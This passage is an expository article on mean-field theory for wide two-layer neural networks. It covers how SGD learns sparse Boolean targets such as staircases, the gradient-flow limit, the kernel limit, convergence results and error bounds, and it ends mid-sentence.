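# Mean-field analysis of two-layer neural networks under linear scaling and what it says about feature learning

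## What kind of network, training and target are being studied?

Mean-field analysis describes how a very wide neural network changes during training by following the distribution of weights across its neurons rather than each neuron separately, much as physicists track the distribution of molecular speeds in a gas. For a network with two layers of weights, the description becomes exact as the number of neurons grows without bound and the training step size shrinks. Since 2018, theorists have used it to study what such networks learn. Their most precise results concern targets that depend on only a few of many input variables, when the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of input variables (linear scaling).

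The setting is deliberately simple so that one can prove what happens, and nobody trains a commercial model this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such solvable settings to the hydrogen atom in physics. Its examples include multi-index models, in which the output depends on a few directions in input space. A target that depends on a few individual inputs is the simplest kind of multi-index model.

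### The network and its training

The network takes a list x of d numbers and returns a single number:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to N.

Each of the N terms is a neuron. Neuron j has a vector w_j of d first-layer weights, one per input. It computes the weighted sum w_j·x, applies a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by its output weight a_j. The network's output is the average of these results over all neurons. The main simulation in *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) uses a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve) shifted slightly to one side as σ.

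Before training, each a_j is drawn from a fixed bounded distribution, and each first-layer weight from a symmetric distribution whose spread shrinks like 1/√d. This scaling keeps the typical size of w_j·x roughly constant as d grows. Every input coordinate gets its weights from the same distribution, so the untrained network has no information about which coordinates matter.

Training proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the procedure draws a batch of b new samples, each a pair of an input x and its label y, and compares the network's output with the label. Under the squared loss, (y − f(x))², the updates for neuron j are

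a_j ← a_j + η × average of (y − f(x)) σ(w_j·x)

w_j ← w_j + η × average of (y − f(x)) a_j σ′(w_j·x) x

The averages run over the batch, σ′ is the slope of σ, and η is the step size. η absorbs the factor 1/N from the front of the network, so a neuron moves by an amount of order η per step regardless of the network's width. Abbe and colleagues also allow different step sizes for the two layers and an optional penalty on large weights.

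Most of what follows depends on the second update, which changes the weight on input x_i by an average that contains x_i as a factor. The weight therefore drifts steadily in one direction only if x_i, combined with the neuron's current response, is statistically related to the remaining error.

This procedure is called online SGD because it never uses a sample twice, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. The number of samples n is b times the number of steps, so for a given batch size, the amount of data a target needs determines how many steps training takes. The measure of success is the test error, the average of (f\*(x) − f(x))² over new inputs, where f\* is the target function that generates the labels, possibly with bounded noise added.

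### Sparse targets and their monomials

Each sample x is drawn uniformly from {±1}^d, so its d inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The relevant inputs therefore have the same distribution as the irrelevant ones, and telling them apart requires the labels.

A target is sparse if its value depends on only P of the d inputs, where P stays fixed as d grows. Those P inputs are the target's support, and the learner does not know which they are. If we call them z₁, …, z_P, then f\*(x) = h(z₁, …, z_P) for some function h. Computer scientists call such functions juntas, and Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) describe them in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* as a canonical model of sparse feature learning.

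Any function of ±1 inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of distinct inputs, such as z₁ or z₁z₂z₃. Squares never appear because the square of ±1 is 1. The weight on a monomial, called its Fourier coefficient, is the average of the function times that monomial over all combinations of input values. This works because the product of two different monomials averages to zero, which *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) shows in a few lines. Any inputs the two monomials share square to 1 and drop out, leaving a product of one or more distinct inputs, which is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Multiplying the function by a monomial and averaging therefore removes every term of the sum except that monomial's own.

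O'Donnell's first example is the majority of three inputs, the function m that returns whichever sign occurs at least twice. There are eight possible inputs, and for the coefficient of z₁z₂z₃ they fall into four groups:

| Inputs | Number of cases | m | z₁z₂z₃ | m × z₁z₂z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| two +1, one −1 | 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| one +1, two −1 | 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
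| all −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column sums to 1 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −4 over the eight cases, so the coefficient is −½. For z₁ alone, the majority agrees with z₁ in six cases and disagrees in the two where both other inputs oppose it, which gives (6 − 2)/8 = ½. The same holds for z₂ and z₃. For a pair such as z₁z₂, flipping all three signs reverses m and leaves z₁z₂ as it was, so the cases cancel and the coefficient is 0. The constant term vanishes for the same reason. Altogether

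m = ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₃ − ½z₁z₂z₃.

At (+1, +1, −1), for instance, the right-hand side is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should be.

The squares of a function's coefficients always sum to the function's average square (here 4 × ¼ = 1). The test error is the average square of the difference between target and network, so it equals the sum, over all monomials, of the squared gap between the target's coefficient and the network's. An experimenter can therefore see, at any point in training, which monomials the network has learned and which are still missing.

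### Linear methods and feature learning

A linear method fixes a list of features (functions of x) before using any labels, then fits only the weights that combine them. Kernel methods are linear in this sense, usually with an infinite list of features. The network above also becomes a linear method if we freeze the vectors w_j at their random initial values and train only the a_j.

Feature learning here means that the first-layer weights move during training so that they come to depend on the support. The phrase is used more loosely elsewhere in machine learning, but this definition can be checked by comparing the weights on the relevant inputs with the weights on all the others. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, make the same distinction between training with and without feature learning in a simplified model that applies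 a matrix to the inputs and then forms polynomials of the result. The model is a kernel method when the matrix is frozen, but training the matrix changes the kernel to suit the target.

Sparse targets separate linear methods from networks that train their first layer, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in finding the P relevant inputs among d. When P = 4 and the support (the set of relevant inputs) is known, learning the target means filling in a table of 2⁴ = 16 values, regardless of d. When the support is unknown and d = 100, there are 3,921,225 possible supports. A linear method has to choose its features in advance, so the same features must serve all of them. This requires on the order of d^k samples for a target whose largest monomial contains k inputs, as Abbe and colleagues showed in 2022 and extended to Gaussian inputs a year later. A network that can move its first-layer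 weights may be able to find the support and then work with only those inputs.

The obstacle is computation more than data. Suppose the target is the product of three unknown inputs out of 100, with no noise. There are 161,700 candidate triples, and each wrong one agrees with any given label half the time. After 30 samples, the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit every label is about 0.00015, so checking every triple against those samples is almost always enough to identify the support. For products with clean labels, Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, also finds the support quickly. SGD on a standard network uses neither method, and whether it finds the support depends on how the target's monomials relate to one another.

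### Three targets that SGD treats differently

Three examples are enough to show the range of behaviour:

- A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- B = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄
- C = z₁z₂z₃

A is a staircase, meaning that each monomial extends the previous one by a single input. B consists of the four possible products of three inputs chosen from four, and C is a single product of three inputs. All three targets are sparse, depending on P = 4, 4 and 3 inputs. Linear methods find A the hardest because it has the largest monomial, and need on the order of d⁴ samples to learn it, compared with d³ for B or C.

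SGD reverses the order. Abbe and colleagues trained the network on A with d = N = 100 and batches of 150. The coefficients of the four monomials rose one after another, shortest first, until the network had fitted the target. In 2022 they proved that a number of samples proportional to d is enough for A but not for C. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives about d^(k−1) as the number of online SGD steps needed to learn a product of k inputs, hence d² for C. They proved this for Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD, and conjectured it for ±1 inputs. At d = 100, ignoring constants, A would take a hundred steps and C ten thousand.

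How quickly a network learns a target like B can depend on the loss. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (2024), Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro trained a two-layer network on targets with the same four monomials as B but random coefficients. With the squared loss, the test error plateaued, and the number of steps needed to leave the plateau grew faster than d. When they used the absolute loss |y − f(x)| instead, the network learned the target in a number of steps proportional to d.

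The Fourier coefficients partly explain this. In A, the label has an average product of 1 with z₁ and 0 with every other single input, so z₁ stands out. Once the label is multiplied by z₁, z₂ stands out in the same way. In C, the label has an average product of zero with every single input and every pair. Cornacchia and colleagues give this absence of single-input correlations as the intuition for why products are hard for gradient methods. B also lacks these correlations, since its shortest monomials contain three inputs. But B equals z₁z₂z₃z₄ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄), so its labels are −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and a label of 4 occurs only when all four relevant inputs are +1. B's labels therefore do contain information about single inputs, but simple averages of the label don't reveal it.

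In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adserà, Brennan and colleagues introduced staircase functions and proved that deep networks with sparse connections learn them in polynomial time under an unusual, coordinate-by-coordinate form of gradient descent. In their experiment with 30 inputs, a network learned a ten-step staircase but failed to learn the product of the same ten inputs. The 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues turned to ordinary two-layer networks and SGD. Its merged-staircase theorem shows that a number of samples proportional to d is enough for almost every target whose monomials can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input, and is not enough for any target without such an ordering. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues studied other losses by comparing the network with an idealised learner that queries averages over the data. They found that under the squared loss this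 learner needs on the order of d queries for A and d³ for B, while under the absolute loss it needs only on the order of d for both. Staircases have since become a standard test case. In October 2026, Turnbull and colleagues used staircases of up to three steps, with Gaussian inputs of unequal variance, to check a much-simplified equation for the training of two-layer networks.

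## What is the mean-field limit of a two-layer network?

In the mean-field limit, where the number of neurons N goes to infinity and the step size η goes to zero, the distribution of weights evolves according to a partial differential equation. Several groups derived this equation independently in 2018. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) starts from the observation that the loss depends on the neurons only through the distribution of their weights.

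### From N neurons to one distribution

Write θ_j = (a_j, w_j) for the d + 1 parameters of neuron j. The network's output is an average over neurons, so renumbering them changes nothing. All that matters is which parameter values occur and how often. The empirical distribution ρ_N records this by placing a mass of 1/N at each of the points θ_1, …, θ_N. An average over neurons is then an integral over the distribution:

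f(x; ρ) = ∫ a σ(w·x) ρ(da, dw).

When ρ = ρ_N, this formula gives the original network. It also makes sense when ρ is a smooth density, which represents a network with infinitely many neurons.

Now take one training step of one neuron. The updates for a_j and w_j combine into

θ_j ← θ_j + η × average of (y − f(x; ρ)) ∇[a_j σ(w_j·x)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ_j and the average runs over a batch of fresh samples. A single batch can be quite unrepresentative, but when η is small the neuron sees many independent batches before it has moved far, and the deviations mostly cancel. We can therefore replace the batch average with the expected value E over all possible samples. The expected step is −η∇ψ(θ_j; ρ), where

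ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x; ρ)) a σ(w·x)].

ψ is negative when a neuron with parameters θ has an output that correlates positively with the remaining error y − f, which means that adding a few such neurons would lower the loss. Multiplying out the bracket gives

ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′),

with V(θ) = −E[y a σ(w·x)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[a σ(w·x) a′ σ(w′·x)]. The term V depends on the labels and favours neurons that correlate with them. The term U compares two neurons and penalises them for producing the same output, so it works like a repulsion between similar particles. A neuron feels all the others only through the integral, which is their average effect. Physicists call this a mean field.

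Measured in the rescaled time t = η × (number of steps), each neuron moves with velocity dθ/dt = −∇ψ(θ; ρ_t). To get from here to an equation for ρ itself, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, took an arbitrary smooth function χ(θ) and followed its average over the neurons. By the chain rule,

d/dt ∫ χ dρ_t = −∫ ∇χ · ∇ψ dρ_t.

Integration by parts moves the gradient off χ, and since the result holds for every χ, it follows that

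∂_t ρ_t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇ψ(θ; ρ_t)).

This is a continuity equation, like the one for the density of a fluid. The velocity at θ is −∇ψ, so −ρ∇ψ is the flow of mass through θ. The divergence ∇· of that flow is the net outflow per unit volume from a small region around θ, and the density there falls at that rate. The equation is nonlinear because ψ depends on ρ.

This equation does not contain N. If the steps are infinitesimal and the gradients exact, ρ_N solves it for any finite N. Letting N go to infinity only changes the starting point, from N random points to the distribution they were drawn from. SGD approximates the solution with an error that depends on N and η.

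### Gradient flow in Wasserstein distance

Neurons move continuously, so mass cannot vanish from one part of weight space and reappear in another. Mei and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with neurons that occupy two separate regions, with none in between. As long as the gap stays empty, the share of neurons in each region stays constant, even if a different split would lower the loss.

The limit respects this constraint because it is a gradient flow for a particular notion of distance. An ordinary gradient step of size τ on a function F, starting from θ_old, approximately minimises F(θ) + |θ − θ_old|²/(2τ). It lowers F while paying for the distance travelled. To do the same with distributions we need a distance between them, and the Wasserstein distance W₂ measures the cost of carrying the mass of one distribution to the other:

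W₂(ρ, ρ′)² = minimum over γ of ∫ |θ − θ′|² γ(dθ, dθ′).

Here γ ranges over all transport plans, meaning all ways to assign the mass of ρ to destinations in ρ′. For two networks with N neurons each, W₂² is the smallest mean squared distance between paired neurons, over all one-to-one pairings of the neurons in one network with those in the other.

Let R(ρ) = E[(y − f(x; ρ))²] be the expected squared loss. Over a short time τ, the continuity equation takes ρ_t approximately to the distribution that minimises

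R(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρ_t)²/τ.

The loss therefore never rises. It falls at the rate 2∫|∇ψ|² dρ_t, twice the mean squared speed of the neurons, so it stops falling only when every neuron stops moving.

### Convexity in the distribution

The loss is not convex in the weights. Suppose there is one input x, the target is tanh(x), and the network is a single neuron a·tanh(wx). The parameters (a, w) = (1, 1) fit the target perfectly, and so do (−1, −1), because tanh is odd and the two minus signs cancel. If the loss were convex, it would also be zero at their midpoint, (0, 0), but the network's output there is zero and the loss is positive.

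Averaging the two distributions instead of the two weight vectors gives a network with half its neurons at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). Its output is ½tanh(x) − ½tanh(−x) = tanh(x), and its loss is zero. This works in general because f(x; ρ) is linear in ρ, so that mixing two distributions mixes their outputs in the same proportions. The square of a linear expression is convex, hence

R((1 − s)ρ + sρ′) ≤ (1 − s)R(ρ) + sR(ρ′) for every s between 0 and 1.

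Mixing a small share of an optimal distribution into any non-optimal one therefore lowers the loss. Training can still miss the minimum, because mixing deletes neurons in one place and creates them in another, while gradient descent can only move existing neurons. In an extreme case, all the neurons of a tanh network start at zero. The update for each output weight then contains the factor tanh(0) = 0, and the update for each first-layer weight contains the factor a = 0, so no neuron ever moves, whatever the target.

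In 2018, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden stated precisely how a stationary point of training can differ from a global minimum. For these networks ψ(θ; ρ) = a·g(w), where g(w) = −E[(y − f(x; ρ)) σ(w·x)] is minus the correlation between the remaining error and the output of a unit with first-layer weights w. Training is stationary only if g(w) = 0 at the weights that neurons have, while the loss is at its minimum only if g(w) = 0 at all weights. In the tanh network stuck at zero, g vanishes at w = 0 but generally not elsewhere. A proof of global convergence has to rule out convergence to such stationary points.

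### The kernel limit

Infinite width does not by itself lead to the mean-field equation. With a different factor in front of the sum, the same network turns into a kernel method. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, covered both cases by introducing a factor α:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x).

α = 1 is the mean-field scaling. α = √N puts 1/√N in front of the sum, which is the usual scaling for the kernel limit, also known as the lazy limit.

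A rough calculation shows how far the weights move. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. All neurons respond to the same error, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. If each a_j σ(w_j·x) changes by δ, the output changes by αδ, and so δ must be about 1/α. Up to factors that do not depend on N, this is also how far each neuron moves in weight space:

| Neurons N | Movement of a neuron, α = 1 | Movement of a neuron, α = √N |
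|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

The vector w_j starts with a length of about 1, so with d = 100 inputs each of its entries is about 0.1. In the mean-field scaling, a neuron moves about as far as its initial length, which is enough for the weights on the relevant inputs to outgrow the others. In the kernel scaling with a million neurons, even if all of a neuron's movement went into one weight, that weight would change by only about 1% of its initial size.

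The error evolves quite differently from the weights. Let u_t(x) = f\*(x) − f_t(x) be the gap between target and network at time t. If we measure time in units that make the error shrink at a rate independent of α, then

∂_t u_t(x) = −E[H_ρ(x, x′) u_t(x′)],

where the expectation is over x′ and

H_ρ(x, x′) = ∫ ∇[a σ(w·x)] · ∇[a σ(w·x′)] ρ(da, dw).

The kernel H_ρ describes how correcting the error at x′ changes the output at x. It depends on the weights, which move at a speed proportional to 1/α in these time units. As α grows, the error shrinks as before but the kernel hardly changes. In the limit α → ∞, the kernel keeps its initial value and the equation for u becomes linear.

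Mei and colleagues showed in 2019 that by time t, the distribution of weights has moved a Wasserstein distance of at most order t√d/α, and the frozen-kernel approximation of u_t is off by at most order d^(3/2) t²/α. With a large but finite α, a network therefore behaves like a kernel method early in training but can stop doing so later.

Convergence is much easier to prove in the kernel limit, because the error obeys a linear equation and goes to zero if the kernel is positive definite. But training with a fixed kernel is a linear method, and such methods need many samples to learn sparse targets. In the mean-field limit, the kernel changes during training, which makes feature learning possible but convergence hard to analyze.

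### What the 2018 papers proved

In 2018, Mei and colleagues proved that SGD with fresh samples follows the continuity equation, with explicit error bounds. In one of their examples, the network has to separate two Gaussian classes that have the same mean but different spreads. The data distribution is unchanged by rotation, so if the initial distribution of weights is too, it stays that way throughout training. Only the length of w then needs to be tracked, which reduces the equation from d dimensions to one. The numerical solution closely matched histograms from SGD with d = 40 and N = 800. This reduction works only in the limit, since no finite set of neurons is unchanged by every rotation. Mei and colleagues also proved convergence to near-optimal loss in specific examples like this one, and in general for SGD with added noise.

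*Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) rigorously proves the limit as the number of neurons and the number of SGD steps grow together. It also shows that the trained neurons become independent of one another, a property called propagation of chaos. This fits the mean-field picture, in which each neuron responds to the others only through ρ_t, and ρ_t is no longer random in the limit.

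Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived the same equation and a central limit theorem for the random fluctuations around its solution at finite width. They used formal arguments and left the rigorous proofs for later. They also argued that if the distribution of weights converges, it converges to a minimiser.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved a general theorem to this effect. For a network with sigmoid activation, it requires some technical regularity conditions and initial first-layer weights that are spread over all of weight space, as Gaussian weights are. If the flow then converges in Wasserstein distance, its limit is a global minimiser of the loss. They proved a similar result for ReLU (max(0, s)) after rewriting the network so that the gradient flow is well defined.

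The proof is by contradiction, and Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, have since put it in a streamlined form. Since ψ = a·g(w), each neuron obeys

da/dt = −g(w) and dw/dt = −a∇g(w).

Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not a minimiser. Then the limiting g is nonzero somewhere. Assume it lies below −c in some region, for some c > 0 (if it is positive instead, the same argument works with the signs reversed). Late in training, g is close to its limit, so the output weight of a neuron in that region with a > 0 grows at a rate of roughly c or more. The neuron's w moves downhill on g, so g at its position becomes more negative and the neuron never leaves the region. Because the initial weights were spread everywhere and the flow moves them continuously, a positive share of neurons lies in the region at any finite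 time. Their output weights grow forever, so the average of a² goes to infinity, which contradicts convergence. The technical conditions mainly ensure that g has a slope along the region's boundary, so that neurons at the edge move inwards.

The theorem assumes that the flow converges, and it gives neither a time by which the loss is small nor a sufficient number of neurons. Chizat and Bach described their approach as nonquantitative. In their experiments, a modest surplus of neurons was enough for training to succeed. When a ReLU network with 4 neurons generated the labels, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100.

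The theorem gives no convergence rate, which matters a lot for sparse targets. Its hypotheses do not distinguish the staircase A from the three-input product C, although a number of samples proportional to d is enough to learn only the staircase. The theorem applies as t goes to infinity with d fixed, whereas linear scaling keeps t bounded as d grows. The network may well fail to learn a target under linear scaling even if it would learn it eventually.

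### Convergence of the noiseless flow since 2025

Work since 2025 has extended the conditional theorem and produced some convergence rates, though only in special cases. The 2025 overview *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* still describes global convergence for large networks as poorly understood.

In May 2026, Petit and colleagues extended the conditional theorem to GELU and SiLU (smooth relatives of ReLU), to networks with several outputs, and to Gaussian initial values for all weights. These extensions have their own regularity conditions. They also corrected the 2018 proof for bounded activations such as the sigmoid. A sigmoid flattens out when its input is large, so the slope of g shrinks at large weights, and showing that neurons at the edge of the region move inwards takes more care. The corrected proof needs an extra assumption, which sigmoid networks satisfy.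 The theorem still assumes that the flow converges.

*Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) proved convergence outright, with a rate, for one class of infinitely wide ReLU networks. The standard tools for gradient flows do not apply because they need the loss to be convex along the paths by which mass moves from one distribution to another, and R is convex only under mixing. The paper instead showed that if the initial loss is small enough and the distributions are smooth enough, the loss falls at least as fast as a power of t. For inputs on the unit sphere in four dimensions, the guaranteed decay is t^(−2.5) or faster, depending on the smoothness.

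The theorem has heavy restrictions. The inputs must be uniform on a sphere, and the target must be a smooth even function (one with f\*(−x) = f\*(x)) shifted by a suitable constant. The proof requires more smoothness as the dimension increases. Training must also start near the target, though it is unclear whether this is necessary. In the paper's simulations, which used 800 neurons in the lowest dimension, the loss converged even without a close start. But finite ReLU networks are known to have local minima that are not global, so a theorem without any such condition may be false.

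Changing the training procedure can give a faster rate. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) analyses a regime in which the output weights adapt much faster than the first layer. When another network of the same kind generates the labels, the distribution of first-layer weights converges to that network's distribution at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time.

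Any such guarantee is also limited by how slowly the loss can fall in high dimensions. Na and Yang (2025) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* that for some targets on the cube [0, 1]^d with r continuous derivatives, where r < d/2, the loss cannot fall faster than t^(−4r/(d−2r)), at any width and with any number of samples. This is because only networks with very large weights approximate these targets well, and gradient flow increases the weights slowly. For d = 100 and r = 1, the exponent is about −0.04, so reducing the loss to 0.1 would take a time of about 10^24.5, ignoring constants.

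This does not contradict the rate of Chizat and colleagues, who assume far more smoothness. It concerns the worst functions in a very large class, so it does not imply that sparse targets are slow to learn. For sparse targets, one has to derive the training time from the continuity equation.

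## What does linear scaling mean, and how long does the limit hold?

The mean-field equation describes training in rescaled time t, whereas a training budget is a number of samples. Converting between them requires knowing how large the step size η can be, which depends on the input dimension d.

"Scaling" refers to two independent choices here. Mean-field scaling divides the network's output by N, which lets the neurons move far enough to learn features. Linear scaling means that the number of samples n grows in proportion to d. For example, one can train a kernel-scaled network on 10d samples, or a mean-field network on d² samples.

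### Why n proportional to d means bounded time

The mean-field equation replaces each batch average with its expected value over all samples. For the first-layer weights of a neuron, the two can be very different. On a single sample, the update is η times the vector

(y − f(x)) a σ′(w·x) x.

All d entries of x are ±1, so x has length √d, and this vector typically has a length of order √d too. Its expected value has a length of order 1 however large d is, because the component of x in any fixed direction has a mean square of 1. Almost all of a single-sample update is therefore noise.

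Averaging over b samples reduces the mean squared length of the noise from order d to order d/b. Over k steps, the expected updates can add up to a movement of order ηk = t. The noise from independent batches performs a random walk instead, and its squared length grows to about

k × η² × d/b = t × ηd/b.

Since w has a length of about 1, the noise stays small relative to w over a bounded time only if η is a small multiple of b/d. For b = 1, the same condition follows from a single step. An update on the sample x changes w·x by about η|x|² = ηd, so the neuron would overshoot on every sample if η were much larger than 1/d.

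Suppose then that η = cb/d for some small constant c. Reaching time t takes t/η steps of b samples each, for a total of

n = bt/η = td/c.

The batch size cancels, and a number of samples proportional to d corresponds to a time t that stays bounded as d grows.

For example, let d = 10,000, b = 1 and η = 1/d. Reaching time 10 then takes 100,000 steps and 100,000 samples, while d² = 100 million samples would last until time 10,000. The constant c matters in practice. With c = 1, as here, the noise has a squared length of about 10 by time 10, larger than that of the weights themselves. With c = 0.01 it is about 0.1, but reaching time 10 takes 10 million samples.

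### Strong learnability

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues considered two ways to train with that many samples. In the continuous regime, the batches are much smaller than d, η goes to zero, and training takes on the order of 1/η steps. In the discrete regime, the batches are of order d, η does not shrink, and the number of steps is constant. With d = 10,000, one could use 100,000 samples for 100,000 steps with η = 1/10,000, or for ten steps with batches of 10,000 and η = 1. Neurons in the discrete regime move a finite distance at each step, so the limit is a step-by-step recursion instead of a differential equation, but the results carry over with little change.

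Their definition of learnability makes the budget precise. A function h of P inputs is strongly SGD-learnable in O(d) scaling if for every ε > 0 there are constants C and T, depending only on ε and h, with the following property. Whenever d ≥ C, n ≥ Cd and C ≤ N ≤ e^d, some choice of hyperparameters and initial distribution brings the test error down to ε with probability at least 9/10, in at most T/η steps with batches of at most d samples. (This is the version for the continuous regime.)

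The hyperparameters are the activation, the batch size, the step sizes and the penalties on large weights. They can depend on h, but the same choice has to work for every possible support, so they can't encode which inputs are relevant. They also have to satisfy regularity conditions with constants independent of d. For instance, the activation and its first three derivatives must be bounded, which excludes ReLU.

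These conditions and the cap on t ensure that the mean-field limit describes the training. Abbe and colleagues also define a weaker notion, SGD-learnability in O(d) scaling, which drops them. Even if a target is not strongly learnable, a procedure that violates these conditions might therefore still learn it from order d samples, and ordinary SGD might learn it from more samples.

### How accurate is the limit?

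Theorem 3.1 in the 2022 paper bounds the distance between the trained network and the dimension-free dynamics, the equation in P + 2 variables to which the mean-field limit reduces as d grows. Let f_k be the network after k steps and g_t the output of the dimension-free dynamics at time t. Suppose that T ≥ 1, b ≤ d, N ≤ e^d and η ≤ e^(−K₀T³) b/(d + log N). Then with probability at least 1 − 1/N, for every k up to T/η,

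‖f_k − g_{kη}‖ ≤ e^(K₁T⁷) × [ √((P + log d)/d) + √(log N/N) + √(η(d + log N)/b) ].

The left-hand side is the root mean square difference between the two outputs over random inputs. K₀ and K₁ depend on the constants in the regularity conditions but not on d, P or T.

The three terms in the bracket have separate causes. For d = N = 10,000, P = 4 and η = 0.01b/d, they are:

| Term | Cause | Value |
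|---|---|---|
| √((P + log d)/d) | the dimension is finite | 0.036 |
| √(log N/N) | the network has finitely many neurons | 0.030 |
| √(η(d + log N)/b) | the steps are finite and the gradients noisy | 0.100 |

The dimension term appears because the dimension-free dynamics describe the limit of large d, where the many irrelevant inputs together act on a neuron like a single Gaussian variable. Increasing the width or using smaller steps does not reduce this term.

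The width term does not contain d, so the number of neurons need not grow with the dimension. This was the main advance of Mei and colleagues' 2019 bounds, on which the theorem builds. Their 2018 bounds required N to be much larger than d. For the problem of separating two Gaussian classes with different spreads, the 2019 analysis showed that a constant number of neurons is enough, while the 2018 analysis needed on the order of d. Both analyses use on the order of d samples.

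Up to the logarithm, the step-size term is the square root of ηd/b, as in the random-walk calculation above. It is small only if η is well below b/d. The staircase simulation by Abbe and colleagues used η = ½, d = 100 and b = 150, so ηd/b was ⅓ and the term was about 0.6. SGD still followed the dimension-free dynamics closely throughout.

### What the prefactor means for long training

For fixed T, the prefactor e^(K₁T⁷) is constant, so the bound goes to zero as d and N grow and ηd/b shrinks. Strong learnability requires only this, so a target is strongly learnable exactly when the dimension-free dynamics, with suitable step sizes and penalties, can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

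The theorem gives a useful numerical guarantee only for very short training. If K₁ were 1, the prefactor would be 2.7 at T = 1 and about 4 × 10^55 at T = 2. T can grow only very slowly with d, because keeping e^(T⁷)/√d below 1 requires T to stay below (½ log d)^(1/7), which is 1.24 for d = 10,000 and 1.97 for d = 10^100. A budget of d² samples corresponds to a time of order d, and the bound is uninformative for times that long.

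The large power of T comes from comparing the mean-field equation with its dimension-free version, while comparing SGD with the mean-field equation gives a smaller prefactor. In 2019, Mei and colleagues obtained prefactors of e^(KT) when only the first layer trains and e^(KT³) when the output weights train as well. Trained output weights can grow in proportion to t, which makes the neurons' velocities more sensitive to small errors as training goes on. Even e^(KT) multiplied by 1/√N is small only if T is a small multiple of log N.

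### Propagation of chaos

These exponentials come from the standard way of comparing a finite network with an infinite one. Before training, the neurons are independent random draws, a state called chaos in the theory of interacting particles. Training couples them, but they stay independent in the limit of infinite width. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved this property, called propagation of chaos, in 2018.

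The standard proof bounds the gap between a finite network and the infinite-width limit by comparing two copies of the N neurons with the same initial parameters. The first copy trains as an ordinary finite network. In the second, each neuron moves with the velocity it would have in the infinitely wide network. The neurons in the second copy therefore remain independent draws from ρ_t, and their average output differs from that of the infinite network only by a sampling error of order 1/√N.

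It remains to bound the distance Δ between a neuron and its copy. Their velocities differ partly because of sampling error, which contributes some amount ε of order 1/√N, and partly because the neurons are no longer in the same places. If a gap of size Δ changes the velocity by at most LΔ, then

dΔ/dt ≤ LΔ + ε, and therefore Δ(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

This step is called Grönwall's inequality. It guarantees a small gap only if N is much larger than e^(2Lt). With L = 1, e^(2Lt) is about 5 × 10^8 for t = 10 and equals d² for t = log d. For t = d = 10,000, it has more than 8,600 digits.

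The gap between a finite network and its limit sometimes does grow exponentially. For the target z₁z₂, a neuron's weight on z₁ initially grows at a rate proportional to its weight on z₂, and vice versa, so both can grow exponentially. They start at order 1/√d and can reach order 1 after a time of order log d. In the limit of infinite d, they start at exactly zero and never move. A finite network can therefore diverge from its dimension-free limit after a time of order log d, so no proof can guarantee in general that the limit holds for longer.

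The mean-field equation at the actual dimension d, by contrast, starts with weights of the right size. Whether a network of reasonable width follows that equation for a time longer than log d depends on how errors grow along the neurons' actual path.

### Polynomial width for polynomial times

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, proved that for some targets, a number of neurons polynomial in d is enough for the limit to hold over training times polynomial in d. Their setting differs from the one above. The weight vectors w_j stay on the unit sphere, all output weights are fixed at 1, and training uses gradient flow on a fixed set of n samples. The labels are the output of a finite set of "teacher" neurons, with the same activation as the network, plus noise.

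Instead of bounding all gaps by the worst one, they wrote down an equation for each neuron's gap:

dΔ_i/dt = D_i Δ_i − (average over j of H_ij Δ_j) + errors.

The errors are sampling errors of order 1/√N and 1/√n, multiplied by powers of d, plus terms quadratic in the gaps. The matrix D_i describes how neuron i's velocity changes with its own position, and it amplifies the gap where the loss landscape is not convex. The matrices H_ij describe how the displacement of neuron j affects neuron i, and by themselves they can only reduce the mean squared gap. Applying Grönwall's inequality discards this reduction and bounds the gap as if every neuron were always at its most unstable point.

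Besides smoothness conditions, the theorem makes three main assumptions:

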